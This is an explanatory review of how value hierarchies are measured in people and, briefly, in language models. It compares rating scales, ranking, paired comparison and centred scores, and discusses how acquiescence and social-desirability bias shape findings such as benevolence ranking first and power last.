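# Ranking, forced-choice, best-worst and centred scores for measuring value hierarchies in people and language models

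## The values being ranked and the biases that affect ratings

A value hierarchy is the order of a set of values by their importance to a person, or on average to a group. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, and most value questionnaires ask the respondent to rate each statement separately on a scale, so every statement can score high. In a forced-choice format, the respondent must instead prefer some statements to others. One such format is ranking, where the respondent puts the values in order. Another is best-worst scaling, where they pick the most and the least important item from a small set, then repeat this for sets with other combinations of items. Stricter forced-choice formats group only statements that people judge about equally flattering. Researchers can also keep the ratings and subtract each respondent's own mean rating from them, which gives centred scores.

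The choice of format matters for one of the best-known findings in the field, which comes mainly from rating scales. In most countries, people rate benevolence (concern for the welfare of people close to them) near the top of their values and power (status and control over people and resources) at the bottom.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Much of the research on value hierarchies uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. He defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Honesty fits this definition because it can matter at work, in politics and among friends, unlike a view on how to fight rising prices. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) traces ten basic values to three requirements of human life: individuals' biological needs, the coordination of social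 interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups.

In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues refined the list from ten values to nineteen. They split six of the ten into narrower values and added two, face (protecting one's public image) and humility (recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things). The definitions below follow Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021).

| Basic value | Central goal | Narrower values in the refined list |
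|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Undivided |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
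| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural or religious customs | Undivided |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle according to the motives behind them. The order is self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share a sector), security, power, achievement, hedonism and stimulation, which borders on self-direction. Face lies between security and power, and humility between benevolence and conformity. Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning that one action can serve both. Achievement sits beside power, for example, because personal success tends to raise a person's social standing too. Values on opposite sides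 conflict. In Schwartz's example, pursuing one's own success is likely to get in the way of helping people who need it.

Benevolence and power are nearly opposite each other on this circle. Benevolence and universalism form the self-transcendence end of one of its two main dimensions, and power and achievement form the self-enhancement end. When Israeli students completed two of Schwartz's questionnaires, those who scored higher on benevolence in one tended to score lower on power in the other, with a correlation of −0.40 after adjusting for each student's mean rating. With the questionnaires' roles reversed, the correlation was only −0.18, so the opposition is only a tendency, and its strength varies.

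The circle does not determine the hierarchy, so a population could show exactly the same circle and rank power highest. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the structure of values, which is about which values go together and which conflict, from their hierarchy, which is about how important each one is.

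### Two rating questionnaires

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists 56 or 57 values, each with a short explanation, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents rate how far each value guides their own life on a nine-point scale from −1 (against their principles) through 0 (does not matter to them) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The benevolence score is the average rating of helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible, and the power score is the average rating of social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image.

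People with little schooling found this abstract task difficult, so Schwartz and colleagues wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which measures values without mentioning them. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. A benevolence item that Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey begins "It's very important to him to help the people around him", while a power item describes a man who wants to be rich and have expensive things. The current 57-item revision, the PVQ-RR, has three one-sentence items for each of the nineteen values. Its six answers are scored from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and 3 already means "a little like me".

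Both scales deliberately offer more favourable options than unfavourable ones. Only one of the nine SVS options expresses opposition to a value, and only two of the six PVQ-RR options express dissimilarity. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people tend to think it socially desirable to rate values as important, so the scale needs finer distinctions on the favourable side.

### The average human hierarchy

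In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compiled SVS ratings from 63 nations. Their main evidence comes from representative or near-representative samples in 13 of those nations, ranging in size from 170 adults in Jerusalem to 3,120 people in Finland. They then looked for the same pattern among about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54. Schwartz and Cieciuch's more recent PVQ-RR data come from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, who answered in 32 language versions between 2017 and 2020.

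| Value | SVS, 13 national samples (Schwartz and Bardi) | SVS, teachers | SVS, students | PVQ-RR, median of 49 groups (Schwartz and Cieciuch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 | Caring 0.79; dependability 0.73 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 | Action 0.60; thought 0.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 | Concern 0.50; tolerance 0.37; nature −0.11 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 | Societal 0.32; personal 0.28 |
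| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 | Interpersonal −0.16; rules −0.26 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 0.08 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 | 0.23 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 | −0.11 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 | −0.72 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 | Resources −1.33; dominance −1.40 |

The SVS columns show averages across nations. Schwartz and Bardi first shifted each sample's means to centre on 4.00, which moved all ten values in a sample by the same amount, so their order did not change. The PVQ-RR column shows centred scores, in scale points above or below each person's own average rating.

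This order is very similar across nations. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's mean scores for the ten values with the average of the other nations, and the mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The clearest exceptions were the black African samples, in which conformity always ranked first and self-direction was unusually low. The same was true of students in Fiji and the Philippines.

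Power's last place is more secure than benevolence's first place. In the 13 national samples, power is half a point below tradition, the next lowest value, while benevolence leads by 0.30. Among students, that lead is only 0.01, which is not statistically significant. The PVQ-RR medians show the same pattern, with power over resources about 0.6 below tradition and caring only 0.2 ahead of self-direction in action. A fairly small bias in favour of benevolence could therefore explain its first place, but explaining power's last place would require a large bias.

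Most of the 49 groups in the newer data were convenience samples. Statistical tests did not support comparing the mean of a given value between groups, though Schwartz and Cieciuch consider it legitimate to compare whole hierarchies. The items for power and achievement also fitted their intended model less well than the items for other values. On one of the three standard measures of fit, the unmodified model was acceptable in only 22 groups.

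### Acquiescence and social desirability

Two response biases can distort ratings like these. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree, or to rate high, whatever the statement says. An acquiescing respondent might mark "like me" beside every portrait, from the man who helps those around him to the man who wants to be rich, because agreeing is easy. Social desirability is how good endorsing a statement makes the respondent look, and the term also covers the bias towards statements that make them look good. Someone who enjoys giving orders may mark "not like me" beside a portrait of a person who wants others to obey, because the honest answer looks bad.

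Values are by definition desirable goals, and few people want to say that honesty, safety or freedom does not matter to them. Schwartz reports that some respondents call most values highly important, while others stay in the middle of the scale or rate only a few values high. Suppose one person rates benevolence 6 and power 4, and another rates them 4 and 2. Both rate benevolence two points above power, but the first person's rating of power equals the second's rating of benevolence. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the first person cares more about both values or just tends to give higher numbers.

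Acquiescence raises all the ratings, so it doesn't change their order until some reach the top of the scale. It then narrows the gaps, because benevolence cannot rise above 6 but power can still increase. Acquiescence can therefore shrink a lead for benevolence, but it can hardly create one. Social desirability affects some statements differently from others, so it could raise benevolence and lower power in the same questionnaire.

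It is harder to establish whether social desirability distorts value ratings. In *Value priorities and social desirability*, Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues (1997) considered that it might lead people to rate all values as more important, or to give higher ratings to the values that matter in their social environment. They also proposed that the ratings might be accurate, because people who seek approval really do care more about social harmony. Such people should give more weight to benevolence, conformity, security and tradition, and less to power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction.

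In *Value priorities and social desirability*, 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students completed a value survey and the Marlowe–Crowne scale, which measures people's tendency to claim admirable but uncommon habits. Both groups showed the pattern predicted by the social-harmony explanation. The study found weak evidence that social desirability bias raises ratings in general, and no evidence that it shifts them towards the values of the social environment.

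This is more reassuring about differences between people than about averages. If everyone overstated benevolence by one point, its correlation with the Marlowe–Crowne scale would not change, but its mean would be a point too high. Evidence that ratings correlate with behaviour has the same limit. Among Israeli students, Schwartz found a mean PVQ power score of 3.54 for those studying economics and related subjects and 2.66 for those in the humanities. The difference is plausible, but it would be the same if both groups understated power equally.

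Correcting ratings for social desirability may also remove real differences in importance. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that benevolence comes first because families and other close groups depend on cooperation and teach it early. They say that values a society instils for such reasons are socially desirable by definition, but deny that the hierarchy reflects individual respondents' efforts to look good. If that account is right, benevolence is desirable partly because it is important, and a format that cancelled desirability completely would remove some of that importance from the scores.

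### Ipsative and normative scores

Raw ratings are normally used as normative scores, which compare respondents with one another on the same scale. Ipsative scores add up to the same total across all the scales for every respondent, so they show only how a respondent's values stand relative to one another. Ranks are ipsative because anyone who ranks ten values from 1 to 10 without ties produces ranks that add up to 55, and can move benevolence up only by moving another value down.

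Centred ratings also have a fixed total. Because the PVQ-RR has three items for each value, a respondent's nineteen centred scores always sum to zero. This constraint comes from the researcher's arithmetic, and the respondent never has to choose between values. Someone who answers 6 to all 57 items gets nineteen zeros, whereas a ranking task would make the same person put one value first and another last. Centring also does not remove bias towards particular statements, such as flattering ones about helping others.

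Schwartz concluded that the relative importance of the ten values does not depend strongly on the method of measurement, because SVS and PVQ means correlated at 0.95 among Israeli students, 0.99 among German students and 0.83 across two Italian samples. But both questionnaires are rating scales, so a bias they share would not show up as disagreement between them. A harder test is to change the format so that respondents have to choose between values. If benevolence ranks first and power last only because of how people give ratings, both ranks should change under the new format, and they should change most when the statements are equally flattering.

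The same question arises for instruction-tuned language models. After these models have learned to predict text, developers train them to follow requests and behave as an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) reports how six such models completed the PVQ-RR. When a model rates benevolence high and power low on this questionnaire, the ratings may reflect a stable order of priorities or only a learned preference for statements that sound good.

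## Centred scores: what subtracting a respondent's mean removes

Centring is the easiest remedy for biased ratings because it can be applied to answers a researcher already has. *Factor Analysis of Ipsative Measures* (Jackson and Alwin, 1980) traces the word "ipsative" to a 1944 work by Cattell, who used it for scores centred on a person's own mean.

Centring is now routine. The German social science institute GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing the value priorities of people or groups and for correlating values with other variables. Nezlek (2025), in *Rethinking vegetarianism*, calls centring established practice and says its purpose is to eliminate response bias. A simple model of how people produce ratings shows that centring eliminates one kind of response bias but not another.

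### A model of a single rating

Suppose that a rating is the sum of four parts:

rating = true importance + agreement tendency + (desirability bias × item desirability) + error

True importance is how much the value matters to the respondent, in scale points. The agreement tendency is the fixed number of points by which the respondent raises or lowers every answer. The desirability bias is how strongly the respondent favours statements that sound good. Item desirability is a property of the statement, positive for flattering statements and negative for unflattering ones. Error covers misreadings, slips and passing moods.

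Now subtract the same person's rating of power from their rating of benevolence:

difference in ratings = difference in true importance + (desirability bias × difference in item desirability) + difference in error

The agreement tendency cancels because it is the same in both ratings. The desirability term remains unless the two statements are equally desirable or the respondent has no desirability bias. Some forced-choice questionnaires therefore match statements on desirability.

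In the following example, the respondent cares slightly more about power than about benevolence. Error is zero, and the respondent's mean rating over the whole questionnaire is 4.4.

| | Benevolence | Power | Benevolence minus power |
|---|---|---|---|
| True importance | 3.8 | 4.2 | −0.4 |
| Agreement tendency | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Desirability effect | +0.8 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| Rating | 5.1 | 4.1 | +1.0 |
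| Centred rating | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.0 |

The ratings reverse the true order, and centring leaves them reversed. Any desirability advantage above 0.4 points would put benevolence first, and the advantage in this example is 1.4 points.

The respondent's mean rating has the same four parts as a single rating:

mean rating = average true importance + agreement tendency + (desirability bias × average item desirability) + average error

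Subtracting a respondent's mean removes the agreement tendency completely, but it also removes the respondent's average true importance and the part of the desirability bias that lifts all values equally. Without that average importance, centred scores cannot distinguish someone who cares deeply about most values from someone who cares little about any. If a respondent adds 0.6 points to every value because values in general sound admirable, centring removes those 0.6 points, but it does not remove the extra points that benevolence gets over power because it sounds more admirable.

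Under this model, two respondents can differ in true importance and bias yet give identical ratings, and no calculation on those ratings can distinguish them. For example, a second respondent with true importance of 5.1 for benevolence and 4.1 for power, and no biases, would give the same ratings as the respondent in the table. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs information from outside the ratings, such as a measure of how desirable each statement is, or answers in another format.

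### Why centring preserves the order

The result in the table does not depend on the numbers chosen. Let a respondent's scores on two values be *x* and *y*, and their mean rating *m*. The centred scores are *x* − *m* and *y* − *m*, and the difference between them is

(*x* − *m*) − (*y* − *m*) = *x* − *y*

Centring doesn't change the gap between any two of a respondent's value scores, so their order and any ties stay the same. This also holds when a value score is the average of several items, because subtracting the respondent's mean *m* from each item lowers the average by *m*.

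When everyone answers every item, centring also leaves the order of a group's mean scores unchanged. The group's mean centred score on a value is its mean raw score on that value minus the average of all the respondents' own means. That average is the same for every value, so centring shifts every group mean by the same amount. If benevolence ranks first and power last after centring, they ranked first and last in the raw scores too.

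This rule can fail when answers are missing. Suppose one respondent rates benevolence 3, power 2 and security 1, while another skips benevolence and rates power 5 and security 6. The raw means are 3 for benevolence and 3.5 for power, so power ranks above benevolence. The respondents' own means are 2 and 5.5, so the centred means are +1 for benevolence and −0.25 for power, which reverses the order. Centring arguably helps here, because the respondent who gives high numbers contributed to the raw mean for power but not to the one for benevolence.

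Some researchers also divide each centred score by the standard deviation of that respondent's ratings, which measures how widely they spread. Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, explain that this second step is meant to correct for extreme responding, the habit of choosing the ends of the scale. Dividing all of a person's scores by the same positive number preserves their order within that person, but it can change the order of group means. Suppose one respondent rates benevolence 2 and power 6, and two others rate benevolence 5 and power 4. Power leads on the raw means, by 4.67 to 4, and still leads by the same amount after centring. Dividing by the standard deviations, which are 2 for the first respondent and 0.5 for the others, turns every score into +1 or −1. Benevolence then leads by 0.33 to −0.33, because each mild preference for benevolence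 now counts as much as the one strong preference for power.

In his proposal for the European Social Survey, Schwartz objects to this division because it multiplies the effect of errors in individual answers and discards differences in spread. He thinks these differences are real, because some people discriminate more sharply between their values than others.

Medians are another exception, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. The PVQ-RR hierarchy in the previous section lists medians across 49 groups, so its order could differ slightly from that of the raw medians. Within each group, centring complete data would still leave the order of the means unchanged.

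### Ties at the top of the scale

The model treats a rating as the sum of its parts, however high, but a six-point scale stops at 6. Without any agreement tendency, a respondent might score 6.0 for benevolence, 5.5 for security and 4.3 for power. An agreement tendency of 0.7 points raises these scores to 6.7, 6.2 and 5.0, which the scale records as 6, 6 and 5. Benevolence and security then tie, and the lead of benevolence over power shrinks from 1.7 to 1. Subtracting the respondent's mean lowers all three scores equally, so it can't restore the original order or distances. Centring therefore doesn't fully remove the agreement tendency once ratings reach the ceiling.

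Ratings often crowd towards the favourable end of the scale. Lee, Soutar and Louviere call this "end-piling" in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values* and give it as a reason to look beyond rating scales. Among 202 members of a Western Australian consumer panel who completed the SVS, universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all had a mean of 4.36. These means are well below the maximum of 7, and group averages can also tie when people rank the four values clearly but in different orders. Whatever the cause, centring would leave the four means tied.

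### What centring does change

Centring greatly changes comparisons between people. In the previous section, one person rated benevolence 6 and power 4, and another rated them 4 and 2. If those were the only two values, both people would score +1 and −1 after centring. Fischer and Milfont warn that if a researcher measures the body parts of a mouse and an elephant relative to each animal's overall size, the mouse may appear to have the longer tail.

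In Nezlek's American sample of about 1,000 people, the mean centred score for benevolence was 0.39 among vegetarians and 0.64 among everyone else. Vegetarians scored higher on stimulation (−0.39 against −0.69), achievement and universalism. A centred score falls when a person's other ratings rise, so the lower benevolence score means that vegetarians rated benevolence less far above their own average. They may not have rated it lower in absolute terms, so the score doesn't establish that they care less about the people close to them.

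Centring also changes how values correlate with other variables. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, calculated these correlations from raw and centred scores for 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, who had completed a 21-item version of the PVQ. The table shows some of their results, with the raw correlation first and the centred one second.

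| Outcome | Benevolence | Power | Tradition | Person's mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a sense of direction in life | 0.19; 0.04 | 0.07; −0.06 | 0.06; −0.07 | 0.22 |
| Feels positive about oneself | 0.17; −0.02 | 0.11; −0.02 | 0.04; −0.12 | 0.24 |
| Good general health | 0.08; −0.03 | 0.09; 0.01 | −0.10; −0.22 | 0.14 |
| Religiousness | 0.09; 0.02 | 0.02; −0.04 | 0.33; 0.30 | 0.11 |

On the raw scores, people who value benevolence more feel more positive about themselves, but centring the scores removes this relationship. Centring hardly changes the link between tradition and religiousness, because a person's mean rating contributes little to it.

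Some of the change follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose that each respondent has *k* centred scores, and that these always add up to zero. A total that never varies cannot covary with anything, so its covariance with any one of the scores is zero. But that covariance is also the sum of the score's own variance and its covariances with the other *k* − 1 scores. Those covariances must therefore add up to minus the score's variance, and at least one of them must be negative. If all *k* scores have the same variance, dividing by it turns the covariances into correlations. Each score's correlations with the others then add up to −1, and their average is

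−1/(*k* − 1)

With ten values the average correlation between centred scores is −0.11, and with nineteen it is −0.06. With only two values the correlation is −1, even if the two are unrelated. In the 21-item PVQ the rule holds only approximately for the ten value scores, because universalism has three items and the other values have two, so the centred scores sum to zero only when weighted by number of items. A slightly negative correlation between centred benevolence and centred power is therefore not evidence of a psychological conflict between them.

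The constraint also rules out some common statistical methods. Once a researcher knows all but one of the scores, the last one adds no information, and Fischer and Milfont warn that factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that would explain the correlations among many items, gives spurious results with such data. They tested this on 150 students who had completed a 50-item personality questionnaire measuring five traits. They compared the five factors from the centred answers with those from the raw answers, using a coefficient that normally has to reach about 0.95 to count as good agreement. Two factors met that standard, at 0.97 and 0.98, while the other three scored 0.92, 0.86 and 0.77.

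### The dispute over centring

Schwartz considers it "critical to correct for individual differences in use of the response scale". He argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, as when someone gives up an evening's work to help a friend, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to the person's other values. They can do this by centring the scores, or by keeping the raw scores and controlling statistically for each person's mean rating. Schwartz (2021) adds in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that ranking gives only relative importance, while rating gives absolute importance, from which researchers can derive priorities. Schwartz's scoring manual for the PVQ-RR, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred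 scores and which should not.

Lee and colleagues provide evidence for his side. They asked respondents how often they engaged in twenty behaviours, two for each of the ten values, and correlated each value with every behaviour. With raw SVS scores, 111 of the 200 correlations were statistically significant, and 86 of these linked a value to a behaviour that belonged to a different value. People who gave values high ratings also tended to report doing all the behaviours often. After Lee and colleagues controlled for each person's mean value rating and mean behaviour rating, only 20 such mismatches remained. They still worry that such corrections can remove true differences along with the bias.

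That worry is central to the case against routine centring. Fischer (2004), in *Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias*, reviewed research in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* from 1970 to 2002 and found that adjusting scores had become more common in the 1990s. He also analysed the statistical properties of adjusted scores and called results based on them ambiguous. Fischer and Milfont later pointed out that centring assumes, among other things, that people have a fixed amount of something to divide up. This may suit a theory in which motives compete for limited energy, but not a researcher who thinks some people are more motivated than others overall. Fischer and Milfont recommend estimating response styles directly where possible, rather than subtracting a bias of unknown size.

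The tendency to agree is difficult to estimate. Some personality questionnaires address this with reversed items, and Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) used one of them with Australian adults in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. Of its 60 items, half of those for each trait describe the trait and half describe its opposite. A person who agrees that they are talkative should disagree that they are quiet, so the content cancels when all the answers are averaged, and the average mostly measures the tendency to agree. The PVQ has no reversed items. Every portrait describes someone who holds a value, so the average cannot separate the tendency to agree from attachment to values.

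Borg and Bardi think the average should be taken seriously as a measure of attachment. In six samples, they found that a person's mean rating correlated between 0.978 and 0.995 with the first principal component of the ten value scores, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation among them. This component accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation, so centring removes a large part of it. They propose that the component partly reflects "value-guidedness", or how far a person lives by values at all, and predicted that it would go with well-being. The European data fit this prediction. The mean rating correlated at 0.21 to 0.24 with having a sense of direction in life, optimism and feeling positive about oneself, but at only 0.07 to 0.11 with religiousness, attending religious services and meeting friends.

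Acquiescence could produce much of the same pattern. Optimism, for example, was measured by agreement with a flattering statement, and people who readily agree with portraits of values would readily agree with that too. Acquiescence less convincingly explains the correlations with energy (0.17) and general health (0.14), because those answer scales didn't ask for agreement and ran from "almost none of the time" upwards and from "very bad" to "very good". A desire to look good might explain those correlations. Schwartz, unlike Borg and Bardi, attributes the first component to scale use or acquiescence.

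The fit of Schwartz's circle also fails to show whether scores should be centred. Borg and Bardi used multidimensional scaling, which draws a map with strongly correlated values close together. The centred data fitted better in all six samples when they forced the values onto a perfect circle, but the raw data fitted slightly better in all six when they let the values fall anywhere on the map. Both kinds of data produced the expected circular arrangement. Borg and Bardi call it premature to discard mean ratings routinely, but they leave open whether to centre.

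Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, added a common factor to simulated value ratings, for which the true scores were known, and compared the centred and raw scores. Centred scores were more accurate, except when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. In a preprint of the same paper, Rudnev (2020) reported that raw scores did worst when the common factor varied a lot compared with the individual values, and when the values were negatively correlated. Rudnev concludes that both centring and not centring can cause bias, and that no general advice is possible.

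The model of a rating explains this result. Leave out desirability and error, and suppose that the aim is to compare people's true importance on one value. A raw rating misses by the person's agreement tendency. A centred rating misses by the person's average true importance, which centring has subtracted. Centring therefore helps if people differ more in how readily they agree than in how much they care about values on average. How much they differ on average depends on the correlations between the values. If ten values each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of *r*, the variance of a person's average is

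(1 + 9*r*)/10

This is 0.37 when *r* is 0.3 and 0.10 when *r* is zero. When *r* is −1/9, the value that centring imposes, it is zero and centring loses nothing.

Ratings alone do not show how strongly the true importances of different values correlate. In the European data, raw value scores correlated at 0.27 on average, but a general tendency to agree with items would also make them correlate. The spread of people's mean ratings is also ambiguous, because it combines differences in this tendency with differences in average importance. Rudnev (2020) reviews possible sources of the common factor, including response style, social desirability and overall motivation, and finds that none has been proved to be the only one. Deciding whether to centre therefore requires an assumption about what the mean rating contains.

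*An Examination of Different Scale Usage Correction Procedures* (2020) compared several ways of correcting students' answers for scale usage. It found that averages and relationships between variables changed with the method, but what the scales measured did not.

### Desirability in a centred hierarchy

The dispute matters much less for the order of values in a group than for correlations. Schwartz and his critics would get the same order of means from the same complete set of ratings, because centring cannot change it. They disagree about what a person's mean rating contains, but social desirability distorts a hierarchy through the differences between items, which the mean does not capture.

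Averaging over many respondents does not remove desirability bias. Random errors tend to cancel in a large sample, but if most people favour flattering statements, the group's average gap between benevolence and power still includes the average desirability bias multiplied by the difference in desirability between the two values. In the PVQ-RR data from 49 groups, the median centred score for caring was about 2.2 points above the one for dominance. Desirability could account for none, some or all of that gap, and the centred scores would be the same in each case.

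In the European Social Survey proposal, Schwartz presents centring as a correction for scale use. He does not use it to argue that desirability leaves value ratings unconfounded. For that claim he cites the separate study of Israelis and Finns, which could not detect a bias that everyone shares. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out in *On the relative importance of personal values* that although relative importance is central to Schwartz's theory, the instruments used to validate the theory never asked about it directly. Researchers obtained it by centring independent ratings.

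The same limit applies when researchers centre language models' ratings, as some do; *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is an example. Centring is therefore no evidence that a hierarchy with benevolence first and power last is free of social desirability bias, whether people or models gave the ratings.

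## Ranking and sorting values

In a ranking task, respondents compare the values directly, whereas with centring the researcher calculates the comparison from their ratings. Nobody can put every value first, so a tendency to agree cannot affect the order. Ranking also avoids the ties that arise when respondents give several values the top rating.

### The Rokeach Value Survey

The best-known ranking task for values is the Rokeach Value Survey, which the social psychologist Milton Rokeach first published in 1967. Rokeach thought of a person's values as a hierarchy from the start. In a thesis on the early ranking scales, Hollen defines a value system as a ranking of a person's values by importance.

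The survey lists 18 terminal values and 18 instrumental values, each in alphabetical order. Terminal values are end states worth attaining, such as equality, true friendship and social recognition. Instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as being ambitious, helpful, honest or obedient. Respondents rank the values in each list from 1 (most important) to 18 (least important) as guiding principles in their lives. In a shortened version, *Rokeach Values Survey*, they choose and rank only the top five in each list.

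The score for each value is its rank. The ranks in a full list always add up to 171, so they are ipsative. Ranks also omit much of what a respondent might want to express. Suppose someone cares equally about honesty and loyalty, slightly less about courage, and actively dislikes obedience. They must still rank either honesty or loyalty first. The slight drop to courage may then look as large as any other step between neighbouring ranks, and obedience gets the same rank of 18 that it would get from someone who values it but values the other seventeen more.

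Schwartz based his own survey, the SVS, on Rokeach's. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) explain that the first versions of the SVS kept all of Rokeach's items, added others to cover neglected values such as power and tradition, and replaced ranking with rating. They matched Rokeach's items, which a Dutch survey panel had rated, to Schwartz's ten values. The items honest, forgiving, helpful and true friendship all fitted benevolence. The only candidate for power was recognition or status, which also fitted achievement. They could build indexes for eight of the ten values, but not for power or tradition.

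Rokeach's survey is a poor test of whether benevolence outranks power. It has no clear power item, and the nearest equivalent, social recognition, is on the terminal list, whereas honest, forgiving and helpful are on the instrumental list. Respondents rank the two lists separately, so they never have to choose between helpfulness and recognition.

A rank also depends on what else is on the list, because adding a value pushes every value ranked below it down a place. Braithwaite and Law found Rokeach's coverage fairly comprehensive but weak on physical well-being and individual rights. They preferred ratings, with several items for each value. *Multiple interpretations of the rokeach value survey* (1993) reports that people read the value words in various ways, and that the interpretations of all but one value had more than one dimension of meaning. Two people who both rank freedom first may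 therefore mean different things by it.

### Paired comparison and the Q-sort

In a paired comparison, the respondent sees two values at a time and chooses the more important one. A complete set for *k* values has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for Schwartz's ten values and 171 for his refined list of nineteen. A value's score is the number of times the respondent chooses it. These scores also have a fixed total, because each pair adds one point.

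If the respondent is consistent, the scores contain the same information as a ranking, because the top value wins every comparison, the next loses only once, and so on. But respondents can contradict themselves by choosing honesty over loyalty, loyalty over courage and courage over honesty. Such a cycle may show that the person barely distinguishes the three values, but a ranking cannot record it. Simple choices still do not show how far apart the values are, and a value that the respondent rejects can only score zero. Researchers can learn something about these distances by asking how strongly the respondent prefers the chosen value.

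The main practical obstacle to paired comparison is the number of pairs. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) omits some comparisons by design when the list is long. In a survey experiment on the values of liberal democracy, the method took longer than rating scales modelled on the European Social Survey, but its scores were more reliable and had higher construct validity, meaning that their relationships with other measures were closer to what theory predicts.

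In a Q-sort, the respondent places items in columns that run from least to most important. Each column holds a fixed number of items, and the middle columns usually hold the most. An item's score is its column number, so items in the same column tie, and the respondent doesn't have to order them. Researchers have also given this task to language models.

The sociologist Melvin Kohn used a similar procedure to study what parents value in children. Parents chose the three most desirable of 13 qualities and then the most desirable of those three. They also chose the three least important qualities and then the least important of those. This sorts the qualities into five groups of 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1. A parent who considers only one quality unimportant must still put two others near the bottom, and the seven qualities in the middle are not ranked.

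None of the three procedures records how strongly a respondent feels, and this can change a group's hierarchy even when nobody's answers are biased. Of the three people in the previous section, one rated benevolence 2 and power 6, while the others rated benevolence 5 and power 4. Power has the higher mean rating. If the same people rank the two values, benevolence has the better average rank because two of the three put it first. A different order after a change of format therefore does not prove that the ratings were biased.

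Statistical models can estimate distances between items for a group. Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016), in *Two of a kind*, use a model in which each item *a* has a utility *u*, and the probability that a person chooses it first is

exp(*u*ₐ) / sum of exp(*u*) over all the items on offer

The model then removes the chosen item and treats the next choice in the same way. An item whose utility is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen first. These differences in utility measure how consistently people prefer one item to another. If everyone prefers honesty to loyalty, even slightly, the estimated difference will be very large.

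### The arguments for ranking and for rating

Rokeach and Kohn favoured ranking because they thought that values guide difficult choices between attractive alternatives. Almost everyone wants children to be both honest and obedient, so parents differ in which quality they would put first. On this view, a respondent who rates everything "extremely important" has not said which values matter most.

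Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, analysed how 468 American adults rated Kohn's 13 qualities on a five-point scale. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 11% gave the same rating to all but one or two. Krosnick and Alwin attribute much of this to satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. In line with this explanation, people with more education differentiated more between the qualities. The average variance of a person's ratings was 0.32 among those who had not finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates. But parents, who presumably had thought more about the topic, did not differentiate more than people without children.

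Schwartz had four reasons for using ratings instead of rankings in his survey. Respondents can give equal ratings to values that are equally important to them. They can handle longer lists because they don't need to keep all the other values in mind. They can report that they oppose a value by rating it −1 on the SVS scale. Ratings also suit standard statistical methods better than ranks do, because ranks have a fixed total.

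Ranking is also hard work. Munson and McIntyre estimated in 1979 that it takes three times as long as rating the same values. Tired respondents can take shortcuts when ranking, too. Moors and colleagues found that people favoured items near the beginning of the list when ranking but not when rating. Researchers who use ranking should therefore vary the order of the items.

### Similar averages but different correlations

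To compare the two formats, the organisers of the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, randomly gave two-thirds of respondents Kohn's sorting task and one-third the five-point ratings. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, concluded that the two formats produced a similar average order but a different underlying structure. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a working version of their paper, gives the results for 655 parents who sorted the qualities and 318 who rated them. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 4.

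| Quality | Mean score from sorting | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.12 | 3.64 |
| Good sense and sound judgement | 2.46 | 3.31 |
| Obeys parents | 2.38 | 3.30 |
| Responsible | 2.35 | 3.29 |
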